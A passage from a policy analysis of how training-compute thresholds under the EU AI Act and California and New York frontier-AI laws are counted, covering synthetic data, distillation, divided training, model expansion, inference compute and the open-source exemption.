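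A narrow count is easier to predict before training and to check afterwards, because it depends on a few figures about the model or the chips. Many of the items it leaves out are also tiny. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. Tülu 405B was built on that Llama model, and its training on human-style preferences took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original model. Tracking such items precisely would take engineers time and almost never change a model's legal status.

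Synthetic data is a harder case because generating it can take a large share of the total compute. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to exclude that compute from the count. According to the paper, developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset, and it is "technically infeasible to isolate" the compute behind the portions they use.

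The Commission's final rule largely avoids this problem. Because discarded samples count too, a developer doesn't have to trace which ones ended up in the training data. It only needs to know how much text it generated for the dataset and with which model, and can then multiply the number of tokens by twice the model's active parameters. Developers pay for the chips that do this work, and Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to track its compute carefully. The 30% margin allows for gaps in the records.

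The objection is stronger when a developer buys data or generates it with another company's model, because the developer may not know how large that model is and does not control the chips. Erben and colleagues also object to treating companies differently depending on whether they make synthetic data or buy it. A rule that relied on each company's own records would do that, and would give developers a reason to buy synthetic data instead of making it.

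Published estimates may leave out compute that counts toward the EU's threshold. Epoch AI's figures include pre-training and post-training compute but not synthetic data generation, so a model slightly below 10^25 in those figures could be above the threshold under the Commission's rules.

### A single sentence in the state laws

California's law, which inspired those of New York and Illinois, counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A developer therefore cannot count only pre-training. But the law does not mention synthetic data, specify how to estimate compute, or set a margin of error.

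A California developer could therefore argue that generating a dataset happens before the training run and is not part of it. The argument is weaker for the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, because the law names reinforcement learning. A court or the state's attorney general might also read the law more broadly, so a developer that relies on a narrow reading takes a risk it would not face under the EU's more detailed rules.

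The EU's threshold covers only floating-point operations, while California's also covers integer operations. Some experimental language models, such as BitNet, replace many of the usual multiplications with much simpler arithmetic. On a literal reading, some of that arithmetic might fall outside the EU's total.

Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual factor of six operations per parameter per token could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model. A run that the standard formula puts at 10^26 operations would then count as about 2.7 × 10^24. But they derived the lower factor from energy use, which is a poor guide to the number of operations, so a regulator that accepted it would be measuring electricity rather than compute.

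### When operations are not equally useful

Even a complete total gives every operation the same weight. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argues that this assumption has become less realistic. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason through problems, which can improve a model far more per operation than pre-training does.

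Reinforcement learning raised the score of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. This training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, but it had to guess how the two models were related and how much compute the extra training took. The o1 model also uses more compute on each answer, so not all of its improvement comes from training.

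Google would have to comply with these thresholds, so its staff have an interest in pointing out their flaws, but the R1-Zero result supports their argument. A developer with a budget just under 10^25 FLOP can move some of it from pre-training to reinforcement learning and get a model that reasons much better, without changing the total it reports.

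## Can distillation produce a strong model below the threshold?

When a developer distils one model (the teacher) into another (the student), the European Commission counts the student's training compute towards the 10^25 threshold but not the teacher's. A developer could therefore spend most of its compute on a large teacher, train a smaller student on the teacher's outputs, and sell only the student. The Commission's guidelines probably allow this, but it rarely makes sense for a developer that has no other use for the teacher.

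### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose ordinary pre-training gives a language model the text "She poured the coffee into a", which the original writer continued with "mug". Training raises the model's probability for "mug" and lowers it for all other words, including "cup", which would have fit just as well.

In distillation, the teacher processes the same passage first. It might give "cup" a probability of 55%, "mug" 35%, "thermos" 4% and "piano" almost nothing. The training procedure then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to these, by minimising

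L = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

Here p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Ordinary training uses the same formula, with p equal to 1 for the actual next token and 0 for every other token.

The student gets more information from each passage this way, so it can reach a given ability with fewer tokens and less compute. From one sentence, it learns that cups and mugs are nearly interchangeable here and that pianos are not, which would take many sentences to learn in ordinary training. Researchers still disagree about why distillation works. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) mentions this extra information and a less noisy learning process as two possible explanations.

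A developer can also distil through text. The teacher generates answers or worked solutions, the developer discards the poor ones, and the student trains on the rest as it would on human writing. Training on text alone gives the student less information per token than training on the teacher's probabilities. But the developer doesn't need access to those probabilities, so it can use a teacher available only through an API.

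### How much compute distillation saves

Pistillo and Villalobos collected earlier estimates of the savings from distillation. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT, and MiniMA's developers reported using 50 times less compute to distil it from a Llama 2 model. Pistillo and Villalobos concluded that distillation can reduce compute by up to about a factor of ten.

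That figure is partly due to the students' small size, and a student a tenth as large as its teacher may be much weaker. The figure also excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, ran a more controlled study. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's test loss to within about 1%. They found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the student's size.

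Even below that limit, distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer that has to train a teacher for a single student would get a better model of the same size by using all the compute for ordinary training. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student because the student cannot imitate it well enough, a problem Busbridge and colleagues call the capacity gap.

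Other results are mixed. Busbridge and colleagues report that distillation improved Google's Gemma and Gemini models, but they also cite a 2024 study in which it produced weaker models than ordinary pre-training. Their own models are far smaller than those trained with close to 10^25 FLOP, so their findings may not hold exactly at that scale.

### A teacher that is never sold

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains an "Incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and uses it to train a student model below the threshold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) catalogues ways to avoid duties under the AI Act, including distilling a model above the threshold into one below it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that distillation and other techniques may soon make training compute a poor proxy for risk.

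Consider a teacher with 200 billion active parameters that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The student has 30 billion parameters and learns from the teacher's probabilities on 15 trillion tokens. Busbridge and colleagues divide the compute for distillation into three parts, which come to roughly:

- training the student: 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP;
- running the teacher over the student's data: 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP;
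- training the teacher: 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The student's legal status depends on which of these parts count.

| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 8.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher | 5.87 × 10^25 | Yes |

The European Commission excludes the third part. It counts the compute for running a teacher that writes private training text, but its guidelines don't mention a teacher that only supplies probabilities. Its general rule covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which probably includes running this second kind of teacher, so the best estimate of the student's total is 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

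If running the teacher counts toward the threshold, a teacher with more than about 243 billion active parameters would push the total above 10^25 FLOP, given the same student and data. The developer could fit a larger teacher under the threshold by using it for only part of the data, which reduces the compute spent running it. With 5 trillion tokens of distillation and 10 trillion of ordinary training, running the 200-billion-parameter teacher takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the total falls to 4.7 × 10^24.

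A developer would not save money by building such a teacher just to avoid the systemic-risk duties. If 10^25 FLOP costs €50 million, as assumed earlier, the teacher costs €250 million to train and another €30 million to run. Compliance would cost €10 million even at ten times The Future Society's estimate of €1 million.

A developer that already has a teacher, perhaps built for research or to train a family of students, must decide whether to sell it as well as the students. If the developer expects few customers for a large, expensive model, it loses little revenue by keeping the teacher off the market. However, the Commission treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market, so the developer may still have legal duties for the teacher.

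### Is the student a new model?

Another rule in the Commission's guidelines could make the student a systemic-risk model anyway. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and that anything the provider later develops "downstream of this large pre-training run" is part of the same model. If that includes the student, the student is legally a later version of the teacher and counts as a systemic-risk model, however little compute its own training took.

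A student that starts from random weights, rather than parameters copied from the teacher, probably falls outside this rule. The Commission defines a large pre-training run as the foundational run, on a large amount of data, that builds a model's general capabilities. The student's training on 15 trillion tokens fits that definition, so it should mark the start of a new model. The exclusion for teacher training supports this reading, because the exclusion would have little effect if every student counted as the same model as its teacher.

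But the Commission could argue that the teacher and student are the same model. It names distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets "model" broadly. The student's training also comes after the teacher's pre-training run and depends on it. And the exclusion for teacher training applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission evidently thought that the two could sometimes be the same.

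Read literally, those words would let a developer that distils a model into itself leave out the compute originally used to train it. Yet the same annex requires developers to include all compute that directly updates a model's parameters. The Commission may only have wanted to prevent double counting, but it doesn't say so.

The answer is clearer if the student starts from the teacher's weights. Some developers remove part of a large model and then use distillation to restore the abilities it lost. The Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights that a developer reuses, so the total for the student in the example would be 5.87 × 10^25 FLOP.

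The least certain case is a student model trained from scratch, and only briefly, on text from its teacher. The only large pre-training run behind it is the teacher's. Such a model is unlikely to be very capable, though, because it learns much less from a short run on a limited dataset than it would from a large pre-training run.

Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that they do, so a very strong student could be a systemic-risk model with any compute total. But the Commission had not specified how to measure those capabilities when it issued the guidelines, and the developer of a student below the compute threshold would not have to notify the Commission.

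### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to close this gap with a distillation clause in its original bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025). A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

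The clause would have covered a student model whose developer had trained the teacher model but not released it. It would have been less effective for students of other companies' models, because the bill's duties applied only to large developers, meaning those that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that distilled a rival's model would rarely have spent that much.

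A developer could also have argued that its student model fell outside the definition, either because it was not similar enough to the teacher in capability or because training with a teacher that only grades answers during reinforcement learning isn't supervised learning. The clause covered students of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not the students of those students.

The bill counted only the cost of the "final training run" toward its $5 million minimum, and it didn't specify whether a student's final training run included running the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $100 million, and at that price $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the teacher in the example had trained on enough extra data to pass 10^26 FLOP. The student's own training would cost $2.7 million, below the minimum, but adding the cost of running the teacher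 would bring the total to $8.7 million. At the higher price of €50 million for 10^25 FLOP, the student's own training would exceed the minimum even without the cost of running the teacher.

The 2026 amendment removed the clause and, as Cooley reports, followed California's definition of a frontier model instead. That definition also counts a developer's modifications to an earlier model. But a student with fresh weights isn't a modified version of its teacher in the ordinary sense, so the teacher's training probably doesn't count. A court might also conclude that the legislature dropped the clause because it didn't want to cover distillation.

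California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered copies of a regulated model that developers had modified after training. Pistillo and Villalobos think this could have included distilled models, but a student model trained from scratch is not a copy of its teacher.

In the United States, it is less clear whether running the teacher counts toward the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to regulate AI models in use, finds that no existing compute threshold attaches duties to inference (running a trained model). But in distillation, the teacher's inference is also part of the student's training. A developer has a stronger case for excluding that compute if it ran the teacher beforehand and stored the results.

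Even so, distillation helps a developer less in these states than in the EU. A large company that trains a teacher model with more than 10^26 operations must have a safety framework and report on the risks of using the teacher internally, even if it never sells the teacher. Distillation lets the company avoid only the duties that would apply to the student.

### Students of another company's model

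A developer can also use a teacher trained by another company. If that teacher was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and is on the EU market, its provider must already assess and reduce its risks, whereas a teacher that was never put on the market may never have been assessed. But the provider's assessment covers only the teacher. The student may behave differently, and its developer may have left out the teacher's safeguards.

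The EU's rule on later development applies only to work by the original provider or on its behalf, so a student model trained by an independent company is not part of the same model. A student with fresh weights isn't a modified copy of the teacher either, so its own compute determines its status. If that compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and the student can generate text, its developer will normally have the ordinary duties for general-purpose models.

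Generating a teacher model's answers for a student to train on takes very little compute compared with regulatory thresholds. Suppose a company pays for a million answers of 5,000 tokens each from a teacher with 200 billion active parameters. Generating them takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.02% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Even a rule that counted all of this compute toward the student's total would rarely push the student over the threshold, although the answers might improve it a lot at the tasks they cover. Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that a team of six built using outputs from GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

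Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies are not frontier developers under New York law if they only use other developers' models, including through an API, or build applications on them. A company that trains a student model does more than that, but it is still a frontier developer under the law only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

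### What DeepSeek-V3's cost leaves out

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model shows how much a narrow count can omit. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many people took this as the cost of developing the model, but DeepSeek wrote that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data.

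DeepSeek also used distillation to improve V3's reasoning, with a model from its R1 series as the teacher. Since the figure covers only V3's official training, it presumably also excludes the cost of training that teacher. The technical report does not give the cost of any omitted item, so readers cannot work out the full cost of development from it.

V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, and these figures are not evidence that DeepSeek was trying to stay below it. But the Commission's method would leave out the experiments and the teacher's training. For a larger model, those omissions could put the counted total below the threshold when the full total was well above it.

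### Why developers distil anyway

Developers used distillation long before any law had a compute threshold, mainly because smaller models are cheaper to run. The student in the example needs about 6 × 10^10 FLOP to generate a token, and the teacher needs about 4 × 10^11. For a service that produces a trillion tokens a day, switching to the student would save enough compute in 26 days to offset the 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP spent on distillation. Smaller models also respond faster and can run on cheaper hardware. A company that sells a student and keeps the teacher for internal use may therefore not be trying to avoid the threshold.

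Legislators may also never have meant to cover a student model that is weaker than its teacher. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On that view, a student well behind the leading models belongs below the threshold, however large its teacher was.

The student may also lack some of its teacher's dangerous abilities. A small model has less room for rare technical knowledge, and a developer that distils through text can leave out subjects such as pathogens. But developers cannot safely assume that this has worked. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student inherits its teacher's biases even when its training data is unbiased, and that small, capable models make it cheaper for bad actors to produce targeted misinformation. Finding out what the student can do requires testing it, which the EU mandates only for systemic-risk models.

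## Can training be divided so that no single part crosses the line?

A company gains nothing by splitting its own training into stages, because the EU, California and New York all add the stages together. Splitting the work between independent companies can keep a model outside the heavier duties, and California and New York allow this for much larger totals of training compute than the EU does. A developer can also grow a small model into a larger one, or use less compute for training and more for each answer.

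### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act's preamble recognises that companies may modify or fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's guidelines therefore set a test. A downstream modifier, meaning a party that changes an existing model and is neither the original provider nor acting for it, becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

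If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is not.

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own changes and the data it added. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is one too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

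In 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications would pass the one-third test. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has since gone far beyond it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. About a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the original model, so Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85%, or 5.7 times the compute used for the original model.

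Composer 2.5 has about 32 billion active parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. At that size, its total training compute would exceed 10^25 FLOP if the original model was trained on more than 7.8 trillion tokens, about half as many as were used for DeepSeek-V3. Cursor would then be the provider of a systemic-risk model in the EU, assuming a model specialised in programming still counts as general-purpose.

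### A model above the threshold with no responsible provider

Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights. Company B, which has no other connection with A, trains the model further with 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and sells the result under its own name. A's model is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. B used less than a third of A's compute, so the indicative test does not make B a provider. The finished model took 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither company has systemic-risk duties.

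If B had used 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have become a provider. Its total, including the compute used to train A's weights, would have been 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP, so all the systemic-risk duties would have applied. B therefore also faces a threshold, at a third of A's compute, where its duties increase sharply.

The gap is fairly narrow. It exists only if A's model was trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and a single modifier cannot take the total above 1.33 × 10^25. On Ho and colleagues' ability score, ten times the compute corresponds to about eight months of progress at the frontier, so a third more corresponds to about one month. B must also know A's compute or be able to estimate it. Otherwise B's limit is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and it has used almost 90 times that.

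B would also be taking a legal risk. The one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission could argue that B significantly changed the model's systemic risk by training it past the threshold. The EU's Court of Justice could agree, since the Act presumes systemic risk for any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, whoever did the training.

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) contained a rule that would have closed the gap. The modifier would have been presumed to be the provider of a systemic-risk model if its compute and the original model's together exceeded 10^25 and it knew, or should have known, the original figure. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the model's systemic risk, because A had no duty to.

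The Commission left this rule out of the final guidelines without giving a reason there. One drawback of the rule is that if A had stopped at 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, a small firm that added 2 × 10^22 FLOP would have had to take on all the systemic-risk duties for a minor change.

### When the companies are not independent

The arrangement fails if A does the extra training itself. A's later work belongs to the same model even after release, so A's total would be 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the consultation draft was less strict, because under it a company's own modifications could create a new model.

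The Commission expects providers to monitor compute throughout a model's life, including training after release, and to notify it if the total will cross the threshold. A developer might object that the Act's preamble counts only work done "prior to deployment", but the Commission disagrees.

The arrangement also fails if B does the training on A's behalf, because the work then counts as A's. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider. The Commission decides case by case who really modified a model, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

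A commercial relationship doesn't by itself mean one company acts for another. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership, through a platform run by a third company. But Cursor sells Composer under its own name, and nothing in the statement suggests Cursor did the training for Moonshot. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests how providers and licensees can deal with these responsibilities in their contracts.

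Subsidiaries are a harder case because the guidelines contain no rule on corporate groups. If A and B had the same parent, the Commission would probably need evidence that one was working for the other, such as contracts, funding or instructions.

### Several modifiers in a row

Suppose company C adds 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP to B's model. If the "original model" is B's, C's limit is a third of 1.19 × 10^25, or 3.97 × 10^24, and C stays below it. If the original model is A's, the limit is 3 × 10^24 and C becomes a provider. The Commission doesn't address this case, or whether to add B's and C's modifications together.

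If each modifier may add a third to the training compute of the model it receives, eight in a row could raise the total almost tenfold. Eight unrelated companies are unlikely to do this. Companies under common control might try it, much as people split a cash deposit to stay below a reporting limit, but the Commission could then argue that the companies were acting for one another.

If C cannot find out how much compute went into B's model, its limit is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for one without. C may not know which limit applies, since neither A nor B had to notify the Commission.

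### How California and New York treat divided training

When a developer trains a model further, both states count that training towards the model's total. A frontier developer must also publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The New York State Senate used the same wording. If company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an independent company B adds another 9 × 10^25, the total is 1.8 × 10^26, but neither company is a frontier developer under this wording. In the EU, B would be a provider because it doubled the original compute.

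Both laws define affiliates as companies under common control, but mention them only in the revenue test. Two subsidiaries of one parent must therefore combine their revenue, but neither law expressly requires them to combine their compute. New York's law partly addresses this by defining a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". Two subsidiaries that planned a training run together would probably count as one person under that definition.

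California's law does not define "person", but it directs courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, so a court might treat a parent company that directed both halves of the training as the developer. New York's regulator can issue rules to implement the state's law, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions.

| Who does the later training | EU | California | New York |
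|---|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A subsidiary of the same parent | Counts if it acts for the original developer | Unclear | Probably counts if they act in concert |
| An independent company, using up to a third of the original compute | Usually creates no new provider | Each company counts its own compute | Each company counts its own compute |
| An independent company, using more than a third | It becomes a provider and counts the full total | Each company counts its own compute | Each company counts its own compute |

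California's vetoed SB 1047 had a different gap. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, but only if the starting model was already covered. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, fine-tuning a smaller model would not have counted. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with 6 × 10^25, and stayed outside the bill despite using 1.1 × 10^26 in total.

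SB 53 fixed this for a single developer by adding up all its training. The lesson for drafters is to apply the legal test to the modified model, whatever the status of the original model. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of SB 1047 defined modification broadly enough to include giving a model tools or removing its safeguards, which can change what a model does with very little compute.

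### How much fine-tuning should count?

Fine-tuning is too common for regulators to track all of it. Pistillo and Villalobos report that it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama in December 2024. They propose counting fine-tuning towards the American threshold of 10^26 operations only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in a single round or across several.

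They chose 15% as roughly the smallest amount of extra training that produces a detectable improvement. In data from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of scaling laws, test loss varied by about 1%, so they required a fall of about 2% to be 95% sure that a model had improved. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, this takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, or 14.4% more, which they rounded up to 15%.

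The result depends heavily on the exponent. An exponent of 0.05 gives 50%. Test loss is also a poor guide to the effects of specialised training. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge a method that greatly improved performance with only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero greatly improved the model's mathematics with about a fifth of the compute used in pre-training. If another company had done that training, it would have exceeded the 15% threshold but not the Commission's one-third threshold.

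Pistillo and Villalobos give an example that doesn't follow from their 15% rule. They write that, under the rule, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. But fine-tuning such a model with 15% of its original compute brings the total to only about 1.7 × 10^25. Reaching the threshold would take another 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 567% of the original compute.

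For 15% to be enough, training the original model must have taken about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The calculation seems to have used 15% of the threshold instead of 15% of the original model's compute. The rule itself still works, but the argument that fewer than ten developers would be affected relies on the same figure.

### Growing a smaller model

In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected studies in which model expansion saved between 20% and 76% of the compute.

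The highest figure, 76.4%, comes from an image-recognition model called DeiT-B. The same method saved 59.9% for a small GPT model and 39.2% for BERT, an early language model. These models are tiny compared with any trained using close to 10^25 FLOP, so the savings may differ at that scale.

With a 50% saving, a developer could use 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model trained from scratch with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU would count the compute used for both the small model and the later training, but the total would still be below the threshold because the developer had actually used less compute.

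Expansion is less useful for dividing work between companies. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, the small model took only 1% of the total compute. A company that expanded another's model in this way would far exceed the one-third limit.

Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold from 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^24 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings. This would cover some expanded models even though equally capable models trained from scratch would fall below the ordinary threshold. With a saving of 20%, for example, an expanded model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to one trained from scratch with 6.25 × 10^24. Singling out expansion would also be odd, because better data or a better design can save as much compute.

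### Moving compute from training to use

A developer can also train a weaker model and let it use more compute on each answer, for example by generating many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate from studies published up to 2024 that 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about 100 times the training compute. Gains continue further in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times the inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute.

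One proposal is to convert a model's extra inference compute into equivalent training compute and add that to its total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP to generate each token. If its developer raised that to 10^14, the model would count as if it had taken 10^26 FLOP to train.

Avoiding a threshold this way can use more compute than it saves. The developer saves about 10^26 FLOP in training but uses about 10^14 more for each token the model generates, so the saving is gone after a trillion tokens. A large service might produce that many in a day. The approach makes more sense for a developer that has few users or uses the model mainly for its own research.

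Reasoning models have since blurred the boundary between training and inference, because much of their reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts at tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes attempts that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and reports training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task and learns from them. The EU's 10^25 threshold probably covers the compute used for both steps, while the state laws mention reinforcement learning but not generating the attempts. None of these laws counts the compute a finished model uses to answer customers.

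However, the attempts might not count in the one-third test. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so if the model trains once on each attempt, leaving out the compute used to generate them would remove a quarter of the total. Company B could then spend 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, count only 2.85 × 10^24, and stay below its limit of 3 × 10^24.

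Counting the compute customers use as well would be difficult because many services let customers choose how long a model reasons. The same weights would then have a different total at each setting, and after an open-weights release the developer would no longer control the setting.

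## How much openness earns lighter duties?

To qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, a developer must publish a model's weights, architecture details and usage instructions, all free of charge and under a suitable licence. It can keep the training data, the training code and most test results secret. The exemption spares the developer some paperwork, but only if the model poses no systemic risk.

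### What a developer can publish

A complete release has six parts. The weights let other people run and adapt the model, and their software needs a description of the architecture to arrange those weights. The training code shows how the developer prepared the data and ran the training. An outsider who also has the training data could search it for copyrighted and private material or, with enough chips, rebuild the model. Documentation explains how the model works and what it is for, and evaluation results show how it did in tests.

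To qualify for the exemption, developers must publish the model's weights, information on its architecture and part of its documentation. The European Commission expects the published documentation to cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and whatever others need to build it into a product. Developers don't have to publish evaluation results, although they can hardly describe a model's limitations without testing it.

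### What the exemption is worth

A qualifying provider doesn't have to keep technical documentation or inform businesses that build on the model, and if it is based outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint an authorised representative there. All providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about that data. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent site's guide to the 2026 amendments, lists 11 changes to the Act, none of them to these rules.

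The exemption probably saves a large company little, since it will have most of the information on file anyway. A small developer outside Europe gains more, because it would otherwise have to appoint a representative. The exemption does not cover the most capable open models. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that it stops "exactly where frontier models start".

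The exemption makes the compute threshold harder to check. According to the European Commission, the technical documentation includes the computational resources used for training. An exempt provider doesn't have to prepare this documentation, so the AI Office has no ready record to check whether a model might be just above 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office can get the number of parameters from the published weights, but it would have to ask for the number of training tokens.

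### The Commission's conditions

The Act requires a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. *Red Teaming AI Policy* warned in June 2025 that the Act did not define free and open-source licences exactly, which left room for companies to claim the exemption while giving little away. The European Commission supplied much of the missing detail a month later. Under its guidelines, any of these terms would disqualify a model:

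- a limit to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on passing the model on;
- a requirement for an extra licence above a certain number of users;
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses;
- a charge for support without which the model doesn't work;
- access only through the developer's own platform, if users must pay or see paid advertisements.

A developer keeps the exemption if it:

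- requires credit, or requires others to share modified versions on the same terms;
- verifies users' identities for safety or security, without unfair discrimination, for example by country;
- forbids uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and objective;
- sells optional support, extra tools or premium versions with advanced features.

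Developers can't demand personal data in exchange for access either. The Commission treats this as a form of charging, unless the data is used only for the model's security and brings no commercial gain. A developer whose download form gathers email addresses for marketing would therefore lose the exemption.

The Commission writes that a licence should place no restrictions on use beyond those on credit and redistribution, but it makes an exception for safety restrictions. It offers no examples of acceptable ones. A developer with a long list of forbidden uses might have to defend each as proportionate.

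### Three kinds of licence

Meta markets its Llama models as open source, but their licences fail these conditions. Under the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company must request a separate licence if it and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before Llama 4 came out. This affects only a handful of companies, and a company that passes 700 million later doesn't need a separate licence. But the Commission says user limits are disqualifying, with no exception for high ones. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same clause.

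Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also denies companies based in the EU, and people domiciled there, the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. This exclusion means the licence can't satisfy the EU rule that anyone may use the model. Meta attributed the exclusion to "regulatory uncertainties" around the AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*.

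Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions, is a much easier case. Its developers released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits research and commercial use, according to DataEthics.eu. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Responsible AI Licenses fall in between. *MusGO* (2025), a framework for judging the openness of music-generating AI, describes them as a more nuanced form of openness because they restrict certain uses. A ban on developing weapons would probably pass the Commission's test, but a ban on competing with the developer would not, because it protects the developer's business rather than the public. A ban on giving medical advice might or might not pass, since it addresses a real risk but also rules out many harmless uses.

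### Publishing only part of a model

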